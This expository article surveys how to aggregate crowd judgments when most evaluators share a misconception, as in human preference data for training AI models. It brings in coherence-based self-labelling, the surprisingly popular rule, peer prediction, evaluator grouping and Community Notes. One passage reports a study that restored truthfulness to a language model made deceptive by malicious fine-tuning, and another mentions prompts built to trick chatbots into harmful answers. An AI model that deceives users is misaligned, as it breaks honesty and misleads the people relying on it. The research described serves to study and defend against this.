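The quizzes had only 20 to 36 questions each, so one question is worth about three to five percentage points. Still, Top-2 beat the majority on all six quizzes and the best individual worker on three. Real people rarely guess uniformly, so the workers probably shared some mistakes, but on these quizzes their mistakes were scattered enough for the experts to stand out.

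An earlier method by Li, Baba and Kashima uses the same kind of agreement. It combines several questions into one "hyper question", and two workers match only if they give the same answer to every question in it. With five questions, two of the experts described above match about 12% of the time, and two guessers about 0.03%. Experts are therefore more than 360 times as likely to match as guessers, compared with about three times as likely on a single question.

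Most preference data offers only two options. Two guessers then agree half the time, and two experts who are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, so telling experts from guessers takes many more items than it would with more options.

These methods fail when evaluators share a misconception, even with unlimited items. In the example crowd, two evaluators from the same group, whether the 70 or the 30, agree on 82% of all items, and two from different groups agree on about 69%. Each of the 70 therefore has 69 close matches, while each of the 30 has only 29, so Kawase and colleagues' algorithm would remove the 30 first and return an "expert core" of people who hold the false belief. It would return the same people in the second world, where they are the experts.

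Methods that use voting patterns to find unreliable workers have the same limitation. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes methods that assume an honest majority and penalise workers who often disagree with it. For every item on which workers disagree, one of the algorithms divides one penalty point among those who chose the first answer and another among those who chose the second, so each worker in the smaller group receives a larger penalty. On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with these methods improved the accuracy of standard aggregation algorithms by 9.8% on average. In the example crowd, however, the 30 informed evaluators would receive an average penalty about 12% higher than the other 70, and a developer who removed the workers with the highest penalties would remove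 more of the people who were right.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit that resembles the two worlds. If honest workers are always right, k adversaries who know how the honest workers voted can make themselves indistinguishable from k of them, and then no algorithm can do better than guess which group is honest. They had deliberate attackers in mind, but evaluators who share a false belief don't need to plan or know each other's votes, because the belief already leads them to the same answers.

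### What a pretrained model can add

All of these methods would give the same results if the questions and answers were replaced with item numbers. The two-worlds argument depends on the methods ignoring this content. Someone who can read the item and knows the subject can tell whether X or Y is true, so a natural response is to use the knowledge a language model has gained from its training text.

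An ordinary reward model also takes the answers as input, but it learns to predict the evaluators' choices. Adding a language model as a 101st voter would not help much either. If it were right 90% of the time, its vote would have a weight of 2.2, compared with the false answer's lead of 98.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, left out human votes altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false and searches for the labels that fit together best. It scores a set of labels by

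score = α × Σ log P(label of a claim, given all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

where α is a fixed weight. The first term is high when the model can confidently predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. The second penalises labels that cannot all be right, such as rating A above B and B above A. Without it, the method sometimes gives every claim the same label, which is easy to predict and useless.

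The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

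On TruthfulQA, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy after training on its own labels, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct ones. This result is the most relevant to shared misconceptions because Lin and colleagues chose the questions for their tendency to attract false answers. However, Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training text, so they could not rule out that it contained the benchmark. The smaller 8-billion-parameter model also did moderately worse when trained on its own labels than on correct ones.

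In another test, five human annotators and a model had to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time, whether it was trained on its own labels or on correct ones. Pretrained models can evidently have knowledge that human labels would not bring out.

The results on preferences are harder to interpret because Wen and colleagues took the majority choice of four people as the correct answer. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired answers, the model's own labels led to 68.0% accuracy and human labels to 65.5%. A higher score means closer agreement with a human majority, so it cannot show that the method corrects an error most people share.

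Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model built from its own labels and one with a reward model built from Anthropic's production human labels. They scored about equally on average, but the first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored them, so the comparison would not reveal any mistake that model shared with the assistants.

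### When another pattern is stronger than truth

Coherence can only bring out a concept that the pretrained model already uses. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task designed to be impossible, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not guess this preference, so its labels were no better than chance.

A more dangerous failure occurs when several concepts fit and the model settles on the wrong one. Whether a model labels statements by what is true or by what most people believe, each label can be easy to predict from the others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the patterns that could be more prominent to a model than truth, though its experiments tested other patterns. In one experiment, a model had to pick the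 correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points.

Canavan and colleagues also asked for labels of political statements that had both a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the political leaning better than the factual rating. Combining many detectors helped only in some cases. The team mostly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a procedure that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. Larger models may do better, as they did on TruthfulQA.

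The same sign ambiguity affects some of the tested methods, which search the model's internal activations for a direction that separates "yes" from "no" answers to the same question. These methods do not identify which end of the direction means "true". Both research teams reported the end that scored better against known answers, which a developer without an answer key could not do.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states formally that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before any training on the task, is a good approximation of the process that generated the data. The paper calls the full procedure semi-supervised because it relies on what the model learned in pretraining.

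For the example crowd, this means assuming that the pretrained model favours the right answers on the misconception items, and that no competing pattern is stronger, instead of assuming that most evaluators are right on those items. The new assumption can be better because training text includes textbooks and corrections that many evaluators have never read. But it can also fail for the same reason as the old one, because much of the training text comes from people who hold the misconception. Canavan and colleagues warn that without known answers for the task, a developer may not notice that coherent labels are false until the system causes harm.

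## Can asking people to predict each other's answers reveal a wrong majority?

A developer can get information beyond the votes from a pretrained model, or from the evaluators themselves by asking them additional questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. They select the answer that is more common than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. A minority answer can win under this rule if people expected it to be even less common.

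### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

Philadelphia is a large and historically important city in Pennsylvania, but the state's capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% of a crowd wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital. These yes-voters see nothing difficult in the question and predict that 85% of people will say yes. The no-voters know about Harrisburg, but they also know that many people don't, so they predict 75%. The average prediction is

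0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 75% = 81.5%

Only 65% said yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted. "No" got 35% of the votes against a predicted 18.5%, so the rule selects "no".

The numbers are invented, but Prelec and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked real people the question. Most people said yes and expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The researchers also asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. More people said yes than the crowd had predicted, so the rule kept the majority's correct answer.

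Weighting votes by people's stated confidence still left the wrong answer ahead on the Philadelphia question, because yes-voters and no-voters were about equally confident.

### What predictions add to votes

Prelec and colleagues built simplified versions of the two questions to show that votes and confidence can be insufficient to identify the right answer, even with ideal respondents. These respondents do not know the right answer, but they know what share of people would say yes if the right answer were yes, and what share would say yes if it were no.

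| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Share who would say yes if "yes" were right | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say yes if "no" were right | 67% | 17% |
| Share who actually say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes-voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No-voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |

The votes are identical, as in the two worlds, and here the confidence levels are too, so no method that uses only this information can reliably get both questions right. The researchers also prove more generally that, for any set of votes and confidence levels, any answer could be the right one.

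The predictions differ because they depend on how many people would vote yes if the city were the capital and how many would if it were not. A yes-voter on Philadelphia thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is the capital, and so predicts a yes vote of 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67%, or about 86%. A yes-voter on Columbia is just as confident but predicts only 50%, because fewer people would vote yes on Columbia in either case.

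### The argument behind the rule

To prove this for two answers, let a be the share of people who choose the right answer, and b the share who would have chosen that same answer if it had been wrong.

1. People choose an answer when their own evidence makes it likely enough. Such evidence is more common when the answer is right, so a is larger than b.
2. Someone who thinks the right answer has a probability p of being right predicts that it will get a share pa + (1 − p)b of the votes. This is less than a unless p is 1.
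3. The average prediction is therefore also less than a, unless everyone is certain of the right answer. The right answer gets more votes than predicted, and the wrong one gets fewer.

In the simplified Philadelphia question, a is 33% and b is 5%, and people predict on average that 19% will say no. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) uses the same inequality, that predictions lie between the two possible vote shares, in a mechanism that allows for strategic voters.

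The argument does not need most people to be right, but it makes strong assumptions about what people know of each other. Everyone must start from the same prior probabilities, know both a and b, and apply Bayes' rule correctly. People's evidence must be independent given the right answer, and the crowd must be very large. Even then, the rule only finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that evidence may be misleading.

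Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. If people consider only the case they think more likely, no-voters predict the vote correctly and yes-voters underestimate the no vote, so the rule still works. If some people find the prediction too hard and say 50%, the result moves towards the majority's choice. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon points out that if nobody has useful knowledge of what others think and predictions are 50:50, the rule gives the majority's answer.

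### How well did it work?

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in four subjects.

| Task | Participants | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state's capital? | Groups of 51, 32 and 33 at MIT and Princeton | 50 per group |
| Is this general knowledge statement true? | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 MIT students and 20 art professionals | 90 per group |

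Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where respondents were also asked how confident they were, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The average prediction of how others would answer was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general knowledge items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. Predictions this close to an even split rarely overturn a majority.

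The art study shows that experts can share an error too. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low when they didn't recognise a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all applied the same general knowledge about prices, and the vote counted that knowledge once for each of them. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

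The choice of questions probably favoured the rule. Every statement about capitals named the state's most populous city, which is easy to mistake for the capital, as with Philadelphia. The researchers chose the general knowledge items so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. On a set where the majority is nearly always right, the rule would have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that it could wrongly overturn.

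Replications need many questions to detect the rule's advantage over majority voting. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies, each with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents. The rule was significantly better than majority voting in only 392 of them, though the reverse never happened. A small study that finds no benefit is therefore weak evidence against the rule. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, cite several later studies as support, including one on predicting American football games.

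### From two answers to a ranking

With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore multiply each answer's vote share by a sum of ratios:

V(k) = share voting for k × Σᵢ (k-voters' prediction for i / i-voters' prediction for k)

For k itself, the ratio is 1. With the invented Philadelphia numbers, "yes" scores 0.65 × (1 + 0.15/0.75) = 0.78, and "no" scores 0.35 × (1 + 0.75/0.15) = 2.1. "No" wins because "no" voters expected many "yes" votes, while "yes" voters expected few "no" votes. The formula therefore favours people who can anticipate a mistake over those who make it without realising.

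Predictions are harder to collect for rankings because four options can be put in 24 orders, and few people could sensibly estimate what percentage of others would choose each order. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues asked simpler questions. In one version, people named the most populous of four countries, then ranked the countries by how many others they expected to name each. The method splits each ranking into pairs of options, converts people's predictions into rough probabilities and applies the formula to each pair.

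The researchers recruited 720 online workers to answer 60 questions about countries' populations, films' earnings and paintings' prices. Individual workers named the wrong top option around 75% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They were about as poor at predicting the most common answer. Combining votes with predictions gave a significantly lower error rate. When workers ranked the options in both their vote and their prediction, the method also beat six standard voting rules, including the Borda count, although those rules used three times as many responses.

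Detailed predictions helped more than detailed votes. Asking workers to name one option and predict a ranking gave much better results than asking them to rank the options and predict one winner, and took them about as long. The method needed some known answers, and the researchers used 15 of the 60 questions to tune the conversion into probabilities. Their reported averages include those 15 questions, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

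### When the rule selects the wrong answer

On a misconception item, 66% of the example crowd choose the false answer. If the 70 who hold the false belief predict 85% support for that answer and the other 30 predict 75%, the average prediction is 82%, and the rule selects the true answer.

*The informed people do not know they are a minority.* Suppose the 30 assume everyone knows what they know, and predict that only 10% will choose the false answer. The average prediction drops to 62.5%, below the actual 66%, so the false answer wins. To prevent this, the 30 would have to predict at least 22%. If the other 70 predicted only 70%, the 30 would have to predict at least 57%. People tend to expect others to agree with them. In the studies of state capitals, those who thought a statement was true predicted that 73% of people would call it true, while those who thought it was false predicted 49%.

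*Nobody is informed.* If all 100 evaluators hold the false belief, the true answer gets about 10% of the votes, all of them slips. The rule selects the true answer if people predict that it will get 5%, and the false one if they predict 15%. The result depends on how often people expect slips, not on which answer is true.

*The method can choose a fringe belief if most people underestimate how common it is.* Suppose that 10% of a crowd believe the moon landings were faked. They predict that 10% will say "faked", while everyone else predicts 4%. The average prediction is 4.6%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it. As in the Philadelphia example, the minority knows it is small and the majority underestimates its size. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that everyone knows how many people would say "faked" if the landings were real. Nobody would then predict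 less than 10%, but people often don't know how large a fringe is.

The same thing can happen on easy questions without any fringe. On ordinary items, 90% of the example crowd choose the right answer. If they think the answer is obvious and predict that 95% will choose it, the rule switches to the wrong answer. A rule that corrected the majority on every misconception item but overturned its right answer on a quarter of the ordinary items would be right on 80% of all items, no better than the majority.

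### Paying people to answer honestly

The rule also depends on people answering and predicting honestly. Someone who wants an answer to win could predict very few votes for it, to make its actual share look surprisingly high. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, an earlier scheme of Prelec's that pays people for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than predicted. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which in the Philadelphia example is about +0.64 for "no" and −0.23 for "yes".

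The truth serum belongs to a family of schemes called peer prediction, which reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply one to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a certain answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

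score = ln P(other's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other's answer)

If reading the answer raises the probability the expert assigns to what the other participant said from 50% to 80%, the score is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. A random answer gives the expert no reason to change the estimate and scores zero. If all participants and experts share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to score higher by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score on average. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, if there are enough participants and experts and both come from the same population.

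"Honest" here means reporting what one believes. The proof does not refer to the right answer, so a person who believes that Philadelphia is the capital is honest in saying yes, and the scheme encourages that answer. Peer prediction can remove lies and lazy guesses, but it does not by itself find the truth or correct a shared misconception.

In practice, the scores can still help make a model more truthful. Qiu and colleagues used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters that had become less truthful through malicious fine-tuning. The training restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. But this experiment tested recovery from trained deception, so it is not evidence that the method would correct a mistake that also appears in the models' honest answers.

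Work on incentives for human preference data has a similar aim. Liu, Wang and colleagues study payments that would discourage careless labelling. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes other payment rules that encourage evaluators to report their preferences truthfully. Such payments can make the votes more sincere, but the majority can still be wrong even when evaluators answer truthfully.

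### Panels of language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the surprisingly popular rule on panels of models in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They estimated the models' predictions from how often each pair gave the same answer across a whole dataset, rather than asking the models for them. In a simulation with two options per question and four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, majority voting was right on 85.1% of questions and the surprisingly popular rule on only 79.9%.

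Ai and colleagues suggest that language models have weaker shared biases than human crowds, so the rule has less to correct. The way they estimated predictions also affects the result. With two options, their version of the rule amounts to a vote that weights each model by its average rate of disagreement with the others. Accurate models agree with the others more often, so they count for less. Ai and colleagues also proposed an inverse version, which in effect weights each model by its rate of agreement. It was right on 90.5% of the simulated questions, slightly more than the best single model.

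Neither version uses the kind of knowledge that settles the Philadelphia question. Both estimate predictions from one agreement rate per pair of models across the whole dataset, so the predictions cannot show that a particular question is a trap. If all models are better than chance and err independently, each model is always estimated to agree with the others at least half the time. In the example crowd, the inverse version would give each of the 70 a weight of about 0.78 and each of the 30 about 0.73, which slightly strengthens the false majority. The original version would give each of the 30 more weight than each of the 70 (0.27 against 0.22), but not by enough to change the result.

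The researchers also tested four real models released in 2024, including GPT-4o. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of paired answers with preference labels, majority voting matched 72.2% of the labels, the inverse rule matched 73.3%, and weighting the models by their estimated accuracy matched 73.7%. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, the three methods scored 89.3%, 90.0% and 90.4%, respectively.

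Ai and colleagues then selected 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the accuracy-weighted vote on 24.8%, so even the best method got about three-quarters of them wrong. Researchers could test the surprisingly popular rule more closely by asking each model to predict the others' answers to each question.

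### Could it work for preference data?

As of October 2026, no known study applies the rule to human preference labels for AI training. The UltraFeedback test comes closest, but in that test models supplied the votes and the researchers estimated the predictions.

To use the rule, developers would have to collect several evaluators' votes on each pair, where many projects collect one, and ask each evaluator what percentage of the others will choose each answer. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues found that workers spent longer on each question as the predictions became more detailed. Developers would also have to ask which answer is more accurate instead of which one people prefer, because short replies could be more popular than expected without being correct.

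The rule would probably work best on well-known misconceptions. An evaluator who knows that Cyril Ramaphosa is South Africa's president may well realise that others still think it is Jacob Zuma. But someone who spots an invented statistic in a fluent answer may assume that everyone else will too. If most people miss it, the informed minority does not know it is a minority, and the rule can select the false answer.

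## What does grouping evaluators by their answers reveal?

The surprisingly popular rule requires asking every evaluator an extra question. With votes alone, a developer can still identify which evaluators tend to give the same answers. Grouping evaluators this way in the example crowd separates the 70 who hold the false belief from the 30 who do not, but it does not show which group is right.

If votes are coded as +1 or −1, as in the spectral method, and each of the two possible answers is right half the time, two evaluators from the same group have a covariance of 0.64. Two from different groups usually agree on ordinary items but usually disagree on the 20% of items that involve the misconception, which lowers their covariance to 0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.384.

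The spectral method uses only the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The other eigenvectors describe further patterns in the votes, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows its pattern. For the example crowd, the eigenvalues add up to 100.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Relative weight of each of the 70 | Relative weight of each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1 | 1 | 0.78 |
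| Second | 10.6 | −1 | 3 |
| Each of the other 98 | 0.36 | no group pattern | no group pattern |

The first pattern is the crowd's general agreement, and the second is the split between the groups. If nobody held the false belief, the second eigenvalue would also be 0.36. The split is easy to detect because even if all 100 evaluators judged just 100 items, chance would raise the largest background eigenvalue to only about 1.4.

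The second pattern also identifies the disputed items. When the votes on an item are weighted by this pattern and added up, the total is about 16 in either direction on an ordinary item and about 128 on a misconception item, give or take 11. A developer can therefore learn which evaluators vote together and which fifth of the items divides the groups. Chhan and colleagues similarly used spectral weights to find simulated evaluators with a different goal.

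However, the matrix is the same in the second world, where the 70 are right. Grouping therefore leaves the developer with two candidate sets of answers, and trusted labels could help choose between them. Theorists study a general form of this problem as list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of candidates that includes a good one.

### Groups in a reward model

An ordinary reward model has one score per answer. A mixture model gives each group g its own reward function R_g and its own share w_g of the evaluators:

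P(A preferred to B) = Σ w_g σ(R_g(A) − R_g(B))

Developers can define the groups in advance, for example by country, or infer them from evaluators' choices. One way to infer them works much like Dawid and Skene's method. Developers guess who belongs to which group, fit a reward function to each group's choices, reassign each evaluator to the group whose reward function best predicts their choices, and repeat the last two steps.

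In the example crowd, a member of the 70 is nine times as likely as a member of the 30 to vote for the false answer on a misconception item. By Bayes' rule, two such votes raise the odds that an evaluator belongs to the 70 from 7:3 to 189:1. Ordinary items give no information about membership, because both groups are right on 90% of them. An evaluator who judges ten random items sees two misconception items on average, but about one evaluator in nine sees none.

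The method therefore requires several labels from each person and a record of who gave each one. Without identities, the data show only that 66% of labels on misconception items favour the false answer, which would also be true if there were no groups and every evaluator chose it 66% of the time. In a large crowd, two labels per person on misconception items are enough to distinguish these cases, because 57% of people choose the false answer both times if there are two groups, compared with 44% if there are none.

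*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same anonymous data, so even unlimited anonymous comparisons would not identify the true groups.

Knowing which evaluator gave each answer also matters when evaluators differ in taste. Dumoulin and colleagues repeated their sentence-length test with a single simulated evaluator who liked both short and long sentences. The trained model learned to write both kinds, whereas it had drifted towards medium lengths when trained on answers from two evaluators with opposite tastes.

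A finer method than grouping describes each evaluator with a short list of numbers, called a latent variable, inferred from that person's choices. The reward model takes these numbers as input along with the answer, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. Nobody has to decide how many groups exist, but the method needs labels from each new person before it can infer their numbers.

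Both approaches assume that people's preferences carry over from one subject to another. Halpern and colleagues doubt this, since preferences depend heavily on context and people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply. The assumption is also doubtful for misconceptions, because someone who is wrong about the president of South Africa may be right about vaccines. The same evaluators may therefore split into different groups on different questions. Using smaller groups would capture these splits but leave fewer labels for each reward function.

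### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can be the evaluator's identity, a passing mood or the instructions for the task. A false belief also fits the definition.

They give the example of an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on pooled preferences therefore teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, although the information matters greatly to those students.

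Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But pooled training converges to the Borda count, which depends on how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. With only these two options, the answer that omits the grants ranks higher because 80% of users prefer it.

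Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. In the example, if the low-income students gained two units instead of ten, the average would fall to −0.4, yet every user would make the same choice. Pooled training does rank answers by average benefit when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. A shared misconception violates this condition because it consistently makes the false answer look better and the right one look worse. The average is also the wrong target for a question of fact, because it includes the value mistaken people place on a false answer.

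To detect hidden context, they train a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, an answer has a mean score μ and a spread s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread means that the answer's value seems to depend on something the model cannot see. The method needs no evaluator identities, because it looks for inconsistent choices across the whole dataset.

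The researchers tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which evaluators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They hid which half each comparison came from. They then measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the model can explain from the answers themselves. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which indicated that information was missing.

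They then used the distributions to make the reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution did so 13% of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from the caution, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when it used average scores.

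Zhang and colleagues also used every evaluator's label to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that evaluators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Their AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.16 higher.

These models can show a developer that people disagree about an answer, but the disagreement may come from a misconception or a difference in taste. When a question involves a misconception, people dispute both answers, so a reward model that penalises disagreement could favour a vague third answer that nobody objects to.

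### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses evaluators' positions on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. An algorithm then selects which notes everyone sees, favoring those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. This approach is called bridging.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm while working at Twitter. It predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, by the formula

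predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term represents viewpoint. For a note with a slant f_n of +0.4, it raises the predicted rating from a rater with a viewpoint f_u of +1 and lowers the predicted rating from a rater at −1. The algorithm infers all these numbers from the ratings. X uses no stated attributes of the raters, such as party membership (*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, 2025).

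To fit the formula, the algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each number. The penalty was five times as heavy for μ, i_u and i_n as for the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). The algorithm therefore attributes as much as it can to viewpoint and only what remains to a note's helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its i_n reached 0.40 and rated it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed labelled "needs more ratings".

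Suppose, for simplicity, that the 70 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the 30 have a viewpoint of −1, all raters are equally lenient, and there are no penalties. Then μ + i_n equals the average of the two groups' approval rates regardless of group size, whereas a majority vote gives the larger group more weight.

| Note | Approval by the 70 | Approval by the 30 | Share of all ratings | Average of the two groups |
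|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and both groups accept it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False, but both groups believe it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False, and only the 70 believe it | 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| True, but only the 30 accept it | 10% | 90% | 34% | 50% |

Bridging removes the false note's lead when the groups disagree, but it does not put the true note ahead. It also cannot detect a misconception that both groups share. Wojcik and colleagues recognised that large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful because it matches what they already believe.

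A reward model built this way would have a gap of zero between the two answers on a misconception item, instead of −0.66. In the earlier example of a language model that gives the right answer 90% of the time before reinforcement learning, training with this reward model would leave that figure unchanged, whereas ordinary pooling reduced it to about 1%. This helps when the language model is already right more often than most evaluators. But a small group with a false belief could block a correct majority in the same way.

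After a first round, the algorithm also removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and raters whose own notes did poorly. In the 2022 data, these filters removed about half of the raters. They penalize informed dissenters less than Dawid and Skene's method does, because notes that still need more ratings, as disputed notes often do, don't count towards the 66%. But when both groups share a misconception, the raters who reject it lose credit.

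### How accurate are the notes?

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users. Those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than those who saw the post alone. Those who saw notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, were 22% less likely to agree. Both Republicans and Democrats found the bridging notes more helpful than those chosen by the previous rule, Republicans by about ten percentage points and Democrats by about three.

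Some of this advantage may be luck, because the researchers used the survey to choose among several algorithms. In a second survey, with 15,935 users, the reduction was 26%, though that survey included notes that scored too low for publication. In a later experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost those posts.

These results measure persuasion. A convincing false note could also make people reject a post, so the surveys don't establish that the notes were accurate.

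CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study in which a team led by the University of California San Diego checked the accuracy of a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). This is good evidence about the accuracy of notes on one subject, but it does not show how much bridging contributed, because the figures include no comparison with the notes that a simple majority would have chosen.

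They also don't show how many true notes failed. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious. Poynter (2024) reported that in the three days before the American election of November 2024, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024. Many of the unpublished notes may have been poor or had too few ratings, so these figures don't measure how often one side blocks true notes.

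Organised raters can also interfere. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that rebutted a baseless claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked its followers to rate the note down, and the note lost that status within about a day.

Meta has adopted the same principle for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, people who have usually disagreed must agree that a note is helpful before it is published, and publication does not depend on majority rule. The feature is fully available only in the United States, where it has replaced Meta's third-party fact-checking programme.

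### Error or difference in values?

Groups may also differ because they want different things. Suppose the 70 like long answers, the 30 like short ones, and length decides the choice on 20% of items. If their votes split in the same proportions as before, the covariance matrix again has eigenvalues of 54.1 and 10.6, even though neither group is wrong.

The first case is a factional error, in which one group is mistaken about a fact, and the second is a factional value, in which the groups have different tastes or priorities. A developer should try to correct an error but may have good reason to respect a difference in values.

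Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that values and tastes are the more common cause in ordinary preference data. Evaluators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories and found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Formatting was a factor in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear requests were a factor in 20% and 22%. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

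The classification is a matter of judgement. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study counts causes of disagreement one pair at a time, so it does not show whether the same people give the same answers as each other across many pairs, as a faction would.

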